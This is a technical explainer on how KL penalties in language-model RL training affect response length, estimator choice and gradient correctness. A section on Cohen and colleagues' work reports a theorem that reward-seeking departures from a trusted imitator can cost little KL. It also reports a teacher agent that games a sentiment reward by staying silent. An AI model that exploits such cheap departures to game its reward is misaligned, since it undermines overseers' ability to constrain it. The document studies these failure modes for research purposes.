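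Even a policy that could represent the filtered model collapsed at small β when training started from the reference model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the result depends on the starting policy as well as the objective.

Every response in that experiment had three tokens, so the experiment cannot show an effect on length. But if a policy collapses onto a few right answers, its responses will be as long as those answers. In the two-length example, that could be 100 or 1,000 tokens instead of the predicted mean of 486.

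Collapse isn't inevitable. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, used a toy problem with 100 actions, two separate groups of which earned the reward. GRPO kept using both groups at every β above zero that they tried. They also point out that developers rarely train language models to convergence. Partway through training, response length depends on how far the policy has moved and in which direction, and the formula for π* gives neither.

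## When a policy that has moved away from the reference pays for each extra token

The KL penalty does penalize extra steps when the policy has drifted from the reference model at many prefixes, as policies usually have partway through training. Drift that doesn't increase reward disappears at the optimum, but until then each added token adds to the total penalty.

Let d be the drift, the average per-token KL at the prefixes the policy visits. If extra tokens have the same average KL as earlier ones, each adds β·d to the expected penalty. For example, if d = 0.02 nats and β = 0.05, 200 extra tokens add 0.2, a fifth of the reward for a right answer. With the same d and β = 0.001, 5,000 extra tokens add 0.1.

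### Measured drift

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, published values that can replace the made-up 0.02. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on maths problems alone. Its KL from the starting model was then 0.084 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and 0.019 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. If these are averages per token in nats, the charges are:

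| Drift in nats per token | 200 extra tokens at β = 0.05 | 5,000 extra tokens at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (illustration) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.019 (instruction following) | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| 0.084 (maths) | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Huan and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train a copy of the model on a larger model's correct solutions. This copy's KL from the starting model was much larger, at 0.372 on MATH-500 and 0.283 on IFEval. If a developer fine-tuned this way before RL and kept the original base model as the reference, the penalty at β = 0.001 would start at about 1.9 for 5,000 tokens of maths. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, it would start at zero.

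The drift is very uneven across tokens, so an average can mislead. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared two RL-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B with the base model, token by token, on the trained models' own answers to competition maths problems. More than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no divergence in the version trained with DAPO, a recipe without a KL penalty, and over 98 per cent showed almost none in the other version, SimpleRL. Numerals and operators dominated the low-divergence positions, while common function words and words that steer the reasoning were prominent among the high-divergence ones.

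(These figures use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds ln 2, so they don't convert directly into nats of KL.)

An average of 0.02 nats could therefore mean one nat at every fiftieth token and nothing at the rest. A hundred extra tokens of routine arithmetic might add nothing to the penalty, while a short passage where the policy changes its approach could add several nats. The product β·d is a reasonable estimate for a long stretch of typical text but a poor one for any particular sentence.

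### The effect on stopping

Suppose the policy has reached a point where it could stop, and the reference model would stop there with probability p. Stopping earns a reward R. Continuing adds 100 tokens, with a drift of 0.02 nats each, and then earns the same R. The penalty on those tokens totals 2β, so continuing is worth R − 2β, compared with R for stopping.

Now hold the policy's later behavior fixed and choose the best stopping probability q at this one prefix. In terms of odds, the token-by-token formula from Brown and colleagues gives

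q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp[(R − (R − 2β))/β] = [p/(1 − p)] · e²

If p is 10 per cent, the reference odds of stopping are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by e², about 7.4, gives odds of 0.82, or a stopping probability of about 45 per cent.

The coefficient β cancels because it scales the penalties for the extra tokens and for changing the stopping probability equally. If continuing gains nothing, a smaller β therefore doesn't weaken the preference for stopping. But if continuing raises the expected reward by g, the factor becomes exp(2 − g/β), which depends strongly on β. If the extra tokens raise the chance of a right answer by one percentage point, for example, the best stopping probability is 40 per cent at β = 0.05 and about 0.004 per cent at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, a gain of 0.2 percentage points is enough to offset the drift.

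The effect is stronger when the policy can stop at any token. Return to the reference model with a constant stopping probability p, and suppose that every token that continues the response adds d nats of drift, whatever the policy does about stopping. If the reward doesn't depend on length, the best stopping probability is

q = 1 − (1 − p) · e^(−d)

which is close to p + d when both are small. The mean length is therefore about 1/(p + d). With d = 0.02, a policy whose reference model averages 1,000 tokens does best with a mean of 48, while one whose reference model averages 10 tokens shortens its responses only to 8.5. Fixed drift that earns nothing caps the best mean length at roughly 1/d tokens, or 50 here.

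These calculations give the optimal policy under the KL penalty. Training moves towards that policy only if the update attributes the penalties on later tokens to the decision to continue, and Tang and Munos show that some common losses don't do this.

### Returning to the reference model instead

The policy can also avoid the penalty by matching the reference model on the extra tokens. In the last example, a policy that keeps the reference model's mean length of 1,000 tokens accumulates about 20 nats of KL divergence from drift. Stopping at the rate that minimizes the total KL reduces it to 3 nats, most of which comes from stopping so early. Removing the drift reduces the total to zero without changing the length, so it always improves the penalized objective when the drift doesn't increase reward.

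A network may be unable to do this, because the same parameters produce its distributions for every prefix. An update that makes a useful word more probable in one place also changes probabilities elsewhere. For example, Huan and colleagues trained on maths alone and still measured a KL of 0.019 on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. The side effects of RL were small, though. When the RL-trained model wrote a resignation email, only 14 tokens had a different rank in the base model's list of likely next tokens, compared with 158 for the model trained by imitation.

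An experiment that combined two models suggests how much of the later drift a policy could do without. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a Llama 3 model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without running RL. One method generated the first t tokens of each response with this model and the rest with its reference model. The other used the DPO model only at tokens where its KL from the reference exceeded a threshold. On 1,000 instructions, both methods had a better trade-off between reward and KL than a baseline that blended the two models at every token.

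Much of the DPO model's drift from the reference model therefore produced little reward for its size. Qi and colleagues could remove this drift by switching models partway through a response. Training instead has to produce a single set of parameters that departs from the reference model where the added reward justifies it and matches the reference everywhere else, which may be hard.

### Per-step rewards and early endings

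In other areas of RL, researchers have long known that the sign of a per-step reward can affect when agents end an episode. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier (the discriminator) learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward the harder its actions are to tell from the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that one common reward formula is never negative and another is never positive. Because the code implicitly assigns zero reward after an episode ends, agents gain by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it under the second.

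In their smallest example, an expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back to the first state once before finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the positive rewards an ideal discriminator would give, the direct route returns about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent gets a higher return by taking extra steps.

An agent can learn a good deal from the sign of the reward alone. On Hopper, a simulated robot task with a bonus for surviving, Kostrikov and colleagues froze an untrained discriminator so that every action earned the same positive reward. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. But the positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible.

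A third formula, the discriminator's log-odds that an action came from the expert, is closer to the KL penalty. For an ideal discriminator, this is the log-ratio of the expert's frequency to the agent's, which is much like K1 with its sign reversed. This reward can be positive or negative, but early in training it is mostly negative because the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's actions. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly ended episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of trying to imitate the expert. A policy that has drifted from the reference has the same incentive to stop early.

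They corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the absorbing state, where the agent stays after the episode ends. The KL penalty doesn't need this correction, because zero is already the right value after the stop token. A perfect imitator would still earn a negative reward at every step under the formula that is never positive, whereas a policy that matches its reference model has no KL penalty to avoid by stopping early.

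### Why later tokens can become cheap

So far d has been constant, but it can change during a response because the reference model predicts each token from the same prefix as the policy, including any unusual start. Suppose the reference model would answer an English question in French once in a thousand times, and the policy always does. The penalty for starting in French is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. After a sentence of French, the reference model also assigns high probability to French, so the policy can continue with almost no further penalty.

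Repetition can work the same way. Suppose the policy always repeats a phrase, and the reference model assigns the next repetition a probability of 0.01, then 0.3, 0.8 and 0.95 as the pattern becomes clearer. The KL penalties are 4.6, 1.2, 0.22 and 0.05 nats. By then the reference model may also assign stopping a very low probability, so the penalty would discourage the policy from ending the loop.

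A simple bound shows how far this can go. Suppose the reference model acts like a mixture of predictors, one of which behaves exactly like the policy and has weight w. The reference model then gives every response at least w times the probability that the policy gives it. The log-ratio for a response can't exceed ln(1/w), and neither can the sequence KL:

KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ ln(1/w)

With w = 0.001, the limit is 6.9 nats for a response of any length. The average is then at most 0.069 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.0007 over 10,000. A per-token average taken from short responses would therefore greatly overstate the KL penalty on long ones.

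The reference model doesn't always adapt like this. It didn't in the earlier padding example, where the total KL penalty grew in proportion to length. Small preferences for one synonym over another may also leave too little evidence in the prefix for the reference model to adapt to them.

Measurements by token position show some decline in divergence over the course of a response. Qi and colleagues found that the KL between their DPO model and its reference was high in the early tokens and then fell sharply. In *Sparse but Critical*, the average divergence was highest near the beginning, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end, where the changes affected answer formatting and stopping. Adaptation is one possible reason for the decline. Another is that the opening of a response often determines what follows, leaving both models with fewer plausible next tokens later on.

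*SAVeR²* (2026) reports an exception. Its method trains reasoning models to handle safety-related prompts and is explicitly meant to change more than the first few tokens. The KL from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts but was very low on general prompts. A policy can therefore incur a nearly constant penalty per token on one kind of prompt and almost none on another.

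### A theorem about cheap departures

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the mixture argument. Its reference model is an idealized imitator of trusted humans. The imitator gives every predictor that a computer program could implement a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It then updates the weights on what the humans did.

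Suppose something happens that has never happened before. For every program in the mixture, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until this event and pursues high reward afterwards. The two programs' predictions have been identical so far, so past data doesn't change their relative weights. If the addition takes Δ bits, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on the reward-seeking behavior. By the bound above, the KL of a policy that switches to this behavior is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

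Δ is the length of code needed to describe the reward, the event and a target level of reward, plus a small constant. It has no term for the number of actions left in the agent's life. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which adds no KL divergence and leaves its whole KL allowance for later. More training data helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened, and simple new ones keep occurring.

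### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for this behavior in a real language model. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model, plays the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply is. The conversation ends at 256 tokens, and rewards are not discounted. Mixtral is also the reference for the teacher's words.

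The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, instead of a penalty. At each token the network output the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's to meet that target. Cohen and colleagues trained with PPO for 6 million steps, raising the budget gradually from zero over the first half. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

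The teacher learned to say nothing, because its silence tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5. When allowed 20 nats, the teacher incurred a large KL in the first few empty turns. Mixtral then assigned more probability to further empty turns, so these added little KL. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded turns into the 256 tokens and again added KL essentially only once. When allowed 10 nats, it had too few for the change in spacing and only partly succeeded in establishing the silence.

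Cohen and colleagues then extended the conversations to 512 tokens without raising the total KL budget, which halved the average KL available per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat one. If KL had grown by a constant amount with each token, the agent would have had to depart from Mixtral less often. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

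GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, judged the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 89% of cases and better than the 10-nat agent in 85%. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference model would do in only about one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often, so they suspect that the agent was further from human behavior than from Mixtral's imitation of it.

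One proposal is a more cautious reference model that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its most plausible predictors. An unusual pattern would then still incur a large penalty as long as one of those predictors gave it a low probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute a faithful version of this model, and an agent penalized for diverging from it would sometimes have to ask a human for help.

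The teacher's silence is weak evidence about how the KL penalty affects response length. The agent could not end an episode, so shorter turns left room for more turns, each of which earned another reward. That reward is enough to explain the brevity without the KL term. The experiment also used a hard KL budget instead of the usual fixed penalty, which had proved difficult to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the fixed penalty, and a coefficient large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning much.

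The agent's silence is less closely tied to the theorem than it might seem. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the agent trained only a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. In the theorem, the behavior with a low KL penalty is simple because a short program can specify the search for high reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for a different reason, which is that any language model can easily continue it.

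## Whether the training update carries the charge

A drifted policy's incentive to stop early affects training only if the update counts the penalties on later tokens against the decision to continue. Whether it does depends on where the code puts the KL term.

### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps along a gradient, which gives the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter. For each sampled token, the update multiplies ∇ ln π(y_t|s_t), the direction that makes the token y_t more probable after the prefix s_t, by a weight. The token becomes more probable if the weight is positive and less probable if it is negative.

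Write L_t for K1, the log-ratio, at token t. The sequence KL is the expected sum of these log-ratios, and Tang and Munos derive its gradient in three steps:

1. A change in the parameters alters the log-ratios themselves and also alters which responses the policy generates. The first effect averages zero, because the probabilities after any prefix always sum to 1.
2. The second effect gives every token in a response the same weight, the sum of all the log-ratios in that response.
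3. The log-ratios before token t drop out of its weight on average, because a token cannot change what came before it.

The result is

∇KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ Σ (L_t + L_{t+1} + … + L_T) · ∇ ln π(y_t|s_t) ], with t running from 1 to T

Putting K1 in the reward produces this gradient, multiplied by −β. The code treats each log-ratio as a constant, subtracts β times its value from the reward at that token, and credits every token with the rewards that follow. If the policy continues where it could have stopped, the weight on that choice includes the log-ratios of all the tokens it then generates.

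The weight has a local part, L_t, and a future part, L_{t+1} + … + L_T. The local part, averaged over the policy's samples, gives the gradient of the per-token KL with the prefix held fixed. The future part accounts for how a token changes later prefixes and therefore later penalties.

With KL in the loss, the code computes an estimate at each token and differentiates it directly. Software cannot differentiate through the random draws that produced the prefix, so it treats the prefix as fixed and the gradient lacks the future part. Tang and Munos conclude that such token-level losses give a partial gradient at best. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove the same for a broad family of per-token penalties, so changing the estimator does not restore the future part.

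### The stop decision under each placement

In the earlier example, the reference model stops at the prefix with probability 0.1, and continuing adds 100 tokens and 2 nats of drift but earns the same reward as stopping. A stopping probability of about 0.45 maximizes the penalized objective. Suppose the policy currently stops with probability 0.1, like the reference model.

With K1 in the reward, continuing and stopping both have a log-ratio of zero at this prefix, but continuing leads to an average later penalty of 2β, while stopping leads to none. The updates therefore raise the stopping probability until it reaches 45 per cent, where the penalty for departing from the reference model's stopping probability balances the penalty that stopping avoids.

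When KL is in the loss, its gradient at this prefix is zero because the two models already agree there, so the stopping probability stays at 10 per cent. The loss does pull the distributions for the 100 tokens that follow back towards the reference model. If that succeeds, the drift disappears and the response stays the same length.

(This treats the stop decision in isolation. Through the shared parameters, an update to the later tokens can also shift the stopping probability, in either direction.)

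The charge can be hard to detect even in the reward. At β = 0.001 it is 0.002, against a reward of 0 or 1. If half the answers are right whichever choice the policy makes, about 125,000 responses with each choice are needed before the difference in average reward is as large as its standard error. At β = 0.05 the charge is 0.1, and about 50 responses with each choice are enough. Small charges can still add up because training pools evidence from many prompts, but any effect on length should be much easier to see at the larger coefficient.

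### K1 and K3 in each place

The choice between K1 and K3 matters as well as the placement, because the two have different gradients even though they have the same average. In the two-token example, the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the reference model gives each 0.5, so a useful penalty should lower the log-odds of A. The table shows the weight each version puts on each draw, and the average pull on the log-odds of A towards the reference model.

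| Version | Weight if A is drawn | Weight if B is drawn | Average pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.222 |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.375 | −1.5 | 0.300 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.095 | 0.584 | −0.078 |

Each entry in the last column is the sum, over A and B, of the weight times the probability of the draw times the effect on the log-odds, which is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. For K3 in the loss, that is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.30.

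K1 in the loss has no effect on average. The reference model's probability does not depend on the parameters being trained, so it drops out of the derivative, which is ∇ ln π for every token. This term has a mean of zero and adds only noise to the update. For this reason, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses K1 only as a weight and does not differentiate it.

GRPO puts K3 in the loss, where it does pull the policy towards the reference model. In the example, the pull equals the gap in probability, 0.8 − 0.5. Tang and Munos show that K3's average gradient at each prefix is that of KL(ρ‖π), the KL with the two models swapped. They call this the reverse KL, while most of the other papers call it the forward KL. The pull comes entirely from the correction, ρ/π − 1, which was added to make the estimate less noisy. Doubling the correction would double the strength of the regularization without changing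 the average estimate of the KL.

Swapping the models changes the best policy. If a whole response counts as one action, the policy that maximizes expected reward minus β·KL(ρ‖π) is

π(y|x) = β · ρ(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with equal rewards still keep their reference proportions, so this penalty has no preference for short ones either. It does preserve more wrong answers, because KL(ρ‖π) becomes infinite if the policy drops anything that the reference model would produce. In the earlier example with answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, about 7 per cent of answers are still wrong at β = 0.1, compared with 0.01 per cent under the usual penalty. The mean length is 466 tokens instead of 486.

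GRPO's token-level loss does not exactly optimize this objective. It applies KL(ρ‖π) to each next-token distribution at prefixes the policy generated, whereas the sequence-level version would need prefixes from the reference model. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting update is not the partial gradient of any established sequence-level divergence.

The swap matters for the stop token when the policy almost never stops. Suppose that in the earlier padding example, the reference model would stop with probability 0.99 after each added token, but the policy stops with probability 0.001. The average pull on the log-odds of stopping is 0.989 for K3 in the loss and only 0.011 for the local part of K1 in the reward. But nearly all of K3's pull comes from the one draw in a thousand where the policy stops, and that draw has a weight of −989. On the other draws, the weight is 0.99 for K3 and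 4.6 for K1.

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the K3 weight can never exceed 1 for tokens that the policy overuses, but grows very large for tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. Such a penalty restores a lost stop token through rare, very large updates, and a run may go a long time without one.

Putting K3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign in the two-token example. The code treats each penalty as a fixed number, and the rarer token, B, has the larger one. The update therefore makes B rarer still, which raises its penalty the next time the policy draws it. Shah and colleagues derive that the average gradient is the gradient of KL(π‖ρ) minus the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), or 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078 here. Their derivation also implies that using K3 in both the reward and the loss adds back the missing 0.300 and gives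 the correct 0.222.

For the later tokens, K3 in the reward has the right average, so it does charge for continuing. In the stop decision above, the four versions push on the log-odds of stopping as follows, with each push divided by β.

| Version | Push when the policy stops 10% of the time | Push at 45% | Where the stopping probability settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | +0.18 | 0 | 45% |
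| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | No pull anywhere |
| K3 in the loss | 0 | −0.35 | 10% |
| K3 in the reward | +0.18 | +0.35 | Rises towards 100% |

GRPO's version thus pulls the policy's stopping probability back toward the reference model's at each prefix the policy reaches, but does not penalize the number of tokens. It would lengthen the responses of a policy that had begun to stop too early and shorten those of one that had begun to stop too late.

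### Squared log-ratios and old samples

Liu and colleagues recommend another estimate, K2, which is half the square of the log-ratio. They prove that K2 in the loss has the same average gradient as K1 in the reward, because differentiating K2 gives the log-ratio times ∇ ln π. K3 in the loss is only a first-order approximation to both, accurate while the two models nearly agree.

The proof treats the whole response as a single action. For language models, the gradient depends on whether the code squares the summed log-ratio or sums the squares of each token's log-ratio. Take two tokens with log-ratios L₁ and L₂. Half the square of their sum contains the product L₁L₂, so the first token's weight in the gradient includes L₂. Half the sum of the separate squares has no such product, so the first token's weight is just L₁. Token-level K2 therefore gives the correct gradient for each next-token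 distribution but, like K3 in the loss, omits the charge for continuing.

Training also often reuses responses from a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. A penalty in the reward gets this correction automatically, but Liu and colleagues report that implementations with a separate KL loss usually omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weighting each variant of the penalty needs for an exact gradient. Correcting for old samples does not supply the future part, which Yao and colleagues stress is missing even when every response comes from the current policy.

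### Tests with language models

Tang and Munos ran two experiments with instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the 7,500 competition maths problems in the MATH training set. In the first, they trained the 8B model with a reward for matching the correct answer and compared the reward reached at each level of sequence KL. At every β, training with K1 in the loss took the most KL to reach a given reward, as expected of a penalty with no effect. At β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correctly weighted K1 gave similar results. They suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two directions of KL were almost equal.

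The second experiment had no task reward. The 8B model was trained on its own responses to bring it closer to a 70B reference model. The two models started far apart. Among token-level losses, weighting each token by its own K1 reduced the sequence KL over time, while K3 in the loss made little progress. Adding the future part reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss did, and reducing the noise in that estimate helped further.

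The missing part of the gradient can therefore have a large practical effect when drift is large. But Tang and Munos measured success in this experiment by the sequence KL, which also falls when responses get shorter. A model that differs from its reference by 0.1 nats at every token can roughly halve its sequence KL by writing half as much. They do not report response lengths, so the faster decline could reflect closer imitation of the reference, earlier stopping or both.

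Shah and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the four versions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, sampling five responses of at most 1,024 tokens for each prompt. They used a leave-one-out baseline instead of GRPO's scoring. This baseline subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt and does not divide by the spread of the rewards.

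| Version | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the loss | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at some values and otherwise performed about as well as with no penalty, though the paper is inconsistent about whether Qwen was stable at 0.1. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the added noise, and suggest that bias and noise together explain the collapse with K3 in the reward. The reversed pull in the two-token example would produce such a collapse even without noise.

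Both stable versions did better with a smaller β, and K1 in the reward produced the more accurate models. At β = 0.05 its relative advantage over K3 in the loss was:

| Model | Maths tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues also tested the remedy of using an estimate in both the reward and the loss, on Qwen with β = 0.1. Using K3 in both places trained well and gave the best results on the science questions, while K1 in the reward alone was best on maths. All the versions with a correct gradient beat K3 in the loss alone. Both K1 and K3 worked when the gradient was correct, so the gradient seems to matter more than the choice between them.

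These results don't show what caused the gain in accuracy. Correcting the gradient changes the direction of the KL as well as adding the charge for later tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the charge. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss left the policy with more varied output and a lower KL(ρ‖π) than K1 in the reward, but they say neither finding explains the difference in accuracy.

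They do not report response length, so their experiments don't test the prediction that K1 in the reward shortens responses. The conditions were fairly good for a test, because at these values of β even modest drift puts a large penalty on extra tokens. Shorter responses could also account for part of the gain, because a response that reaches the length cap before giving its answer gets no credit, and a policy that writes less would have fewer answers cut off.

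Liu and colleagues tracked response length in GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at β = 0.5. They applied all penalties in the loss, comparing K1 with no penalty and K2 with K3. K1 produced training curves, including response length, that were nearly indistinguishable from those with no penalty, as expected from its zero average gradient. K2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than K3 did and gave less variable response lengths. Because no run applied the penalty in the reward, these results do not show whether moving it there shortens responses.

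### Adding the future part to GRPO

Moving K1 into the reward is riskier in GRPO than in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are right, with a summed log-ratio of 4 nats for four of them and 8 nats for the rest. At β = 0.001 the penalized rewards are 0.996 and 0.992. Their standard deviation is 0.002, so the normalized scores are +1 and −1. Without the penalty, a group with four right and four wrong answers would get the same scores. A difference of 4 nats therefore counts as much as the difference between right and wrong. Lowering β doesn't help, since it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation equally.

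If the responses with more KL are also longer, GRPO strongly favors the shorter responses to every prompt that the policy has mastered. This is the closest the KL penalty comes to being a step cost at small β, and it results from GRPO's normalization.

Yao and colleagues tested this set-up on three Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and training collapsed on all of them. They had predicted trouble for a more general reason. For right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's normalization amounts to maximizing 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. This function is not linear, so subtracting the penalty before normalizing is not equivalent to subtracting it afterwards.

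Their own method computes GRPO's score from the task reward alone and then subtracts β·(L_t + … + L_T) from the weight of each token. This restores the charge for continuing at its proper size and takes about ten lines of code. They trained on about 12,000 maths problems and measured pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right:

| Model and test | No KL penalty | K3 in the loss | Future part added |
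|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, MATH-500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |

The new method was best on all six tests with the largest model. With the 4B model, the ordinary loss did better on four of the six, though two of those margins were under half a point. The main results cover accuracy, output variety and drift, so they don't show how the method affects length.

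Because K3 is never negative, a future part built from it can only count against a token. In a smaller experiment, Yao and colleagues tried to center it by subtracting the batch's average KL per token times the number of tokens remaining in the response. This is equivalent to adding a reward for each further token equal to the average penalty, so that only drift above the average counts against continuing. On the 1.7B model, the change lowered pass@16 on five of six tests, including a drop from 84.8 to 68.3 on MATH-500. Yao and colleagues think their estimate of the average was too coarse. The subtraction may also have hurt because it depends on the response's final length and therefore changes the objective.

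An ordinary baseline does not cancel the charge in this way. The leave-one-out method of Tang and Munos subtracts the average summed log-ratio of the other responses, which does not depend on the length of the response being scored. *EMA Policy Gradient* subtracts the average over the whole group, including the response itself, and proves that this only scales the gradient down. With eight responses, the gradient shrinks by one eighth, and continuing is still penalized more than stopping if the later tokens have drifted.

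### Sums and averages

So far the penalty has been a sum, but code often divides it by the number of tokens. Suppose a response of 100 tokens has a total KL of 4 nats, or 0.04 per token on average. If the policy adds 100 tokens on which it matches the reference model exactly, the sum is still 4 nats but the mean falls to 0.02.

If the reward subtracts the mean KL, the longer response scores higher. With a coefficient of 5 on the mean, which penalizes a 100-token response as much as β = 0.05 on the sum, the padding adds 0.1 to the reward. Extra text raises the reward when its average KL is below that of the rest of the response. This can happen even if the decision to continue adds KL. In the earlier example of a model checking its answer, the decision not to stop added 4.6 nats and the next 200 tokens added none. The check raises the sum from 4 nats to 8.6 but lowers the mean from 0.04 to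 0.029. Padding that added 4.6 nats at every token would raise the mean and so lower the reward.

If the reward uses the mean per-token KL penalty, extra tokens don't increase the penalty when every token has the same drift. But drift varies widely across tokens, so a policy could lower the mean by writing more low-drift tokens.

Dividing the KL by response length in the loss creates no such incentive. The code differentiates the KL at each token of an existing response, so the length is a constant, and the update does not favor longer responses for having a lower mean KL. The division only scales each token's contribution to the gradient.

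*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind to train small models to answer questions in the user's language from English documents, with a larger model as the reference. It averages the KL over each response, including the stop token. The objective as written subtracts this mean from the reward, which would favor padding. But the implementation applies the penalty as a separate loss with direct gradients, so the update doesn't act on that incentive. The reward also includes a small length penalty to discourage runaway responses.

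Code can also divide by the total number of tokens in the batch, as Shah and colleagues did for the objective as a whole. Consider a batch of two responses, one with 100 tokens and 4 nats and the other with 900 tokens and 9 nats:

| Method | Penalty | Penalty after adding 100 cost-free tokens to the short response | Weight of each token in the short response | Weight of each token in the long response |
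|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, averaged over responses | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean for each response, then averaged | 0.025 | 0.015 | 1/200 | 1/1,800 |
| Mean over the batch | 0.013 | 0.012 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |

The weights are those before the extra tokens. With per-response means, the loss penalizes drift nine times as heavily on a token in the short response as on one in the long response. Tokens in long responses, including the stop token, are then freer to drift. The sum and the batch mean treat all tokens alike, so the long response has nine times as much influence on the update as the short one. A batch mean in the reward would not favor padded responses over others in the same batch either, because they all share one divisor.

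One argument for averaging the penalty is that a sum favors short outputs. When the sum is in the reward, this is true only if the policy has drifted from the reference model on the tokens it would add. When the sum is in the loss, a long response has a larger total penalty, but the gradient doesn't favor shorter responses. The update reduces the total only by changing token probabilities at the prefixes already written.

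The choice of divisor also affects what a given β means. For responses of 1,000 tokens, β = 0.001 on a sum in the reward is equivalent to a coefficient of 1 on a mean. GRPO's original loss avoids this problem because it divides the reward term and the KL term by the same response length. At any one token, the balance between them depends on β and the response's score, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. (Dividing the reward term by length has its own effect on response length, separate from the KL penalty.)

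## Response length in preference-based training with the penalty

Responses usually got longer during RLHF with PPO, which normally puts the KL penalty in the reward. If the penalty strongly discouraged extra steps, it should have made responses shorter, or at least stopped them from growing.

### Longer responses after PPO

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was asked to write a better and a worse reply. The reference model was the instruction-following model that training started from. Most runs used β = 0.04, and a second set used 0.12. Larger values interfered with convergence.

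| Model | WebGPT: tokens | WebGPT: reward | Stack: tokens | Stack: reward | RLCD: tokens | RLCD: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | −0.45 | 203 | 0.05 | 59 | 4.4 |
| PPO, β = 0.04 | 230 | 0.25 | 257 | 0.74 | 94 | 5.5 |
| PPO, β = 0.12 | 120 | −0.06 | 250 | 0.30 | 97 | 5.2 |

(Each data set has its own reward model, so rewards are comparable only within a data set.)

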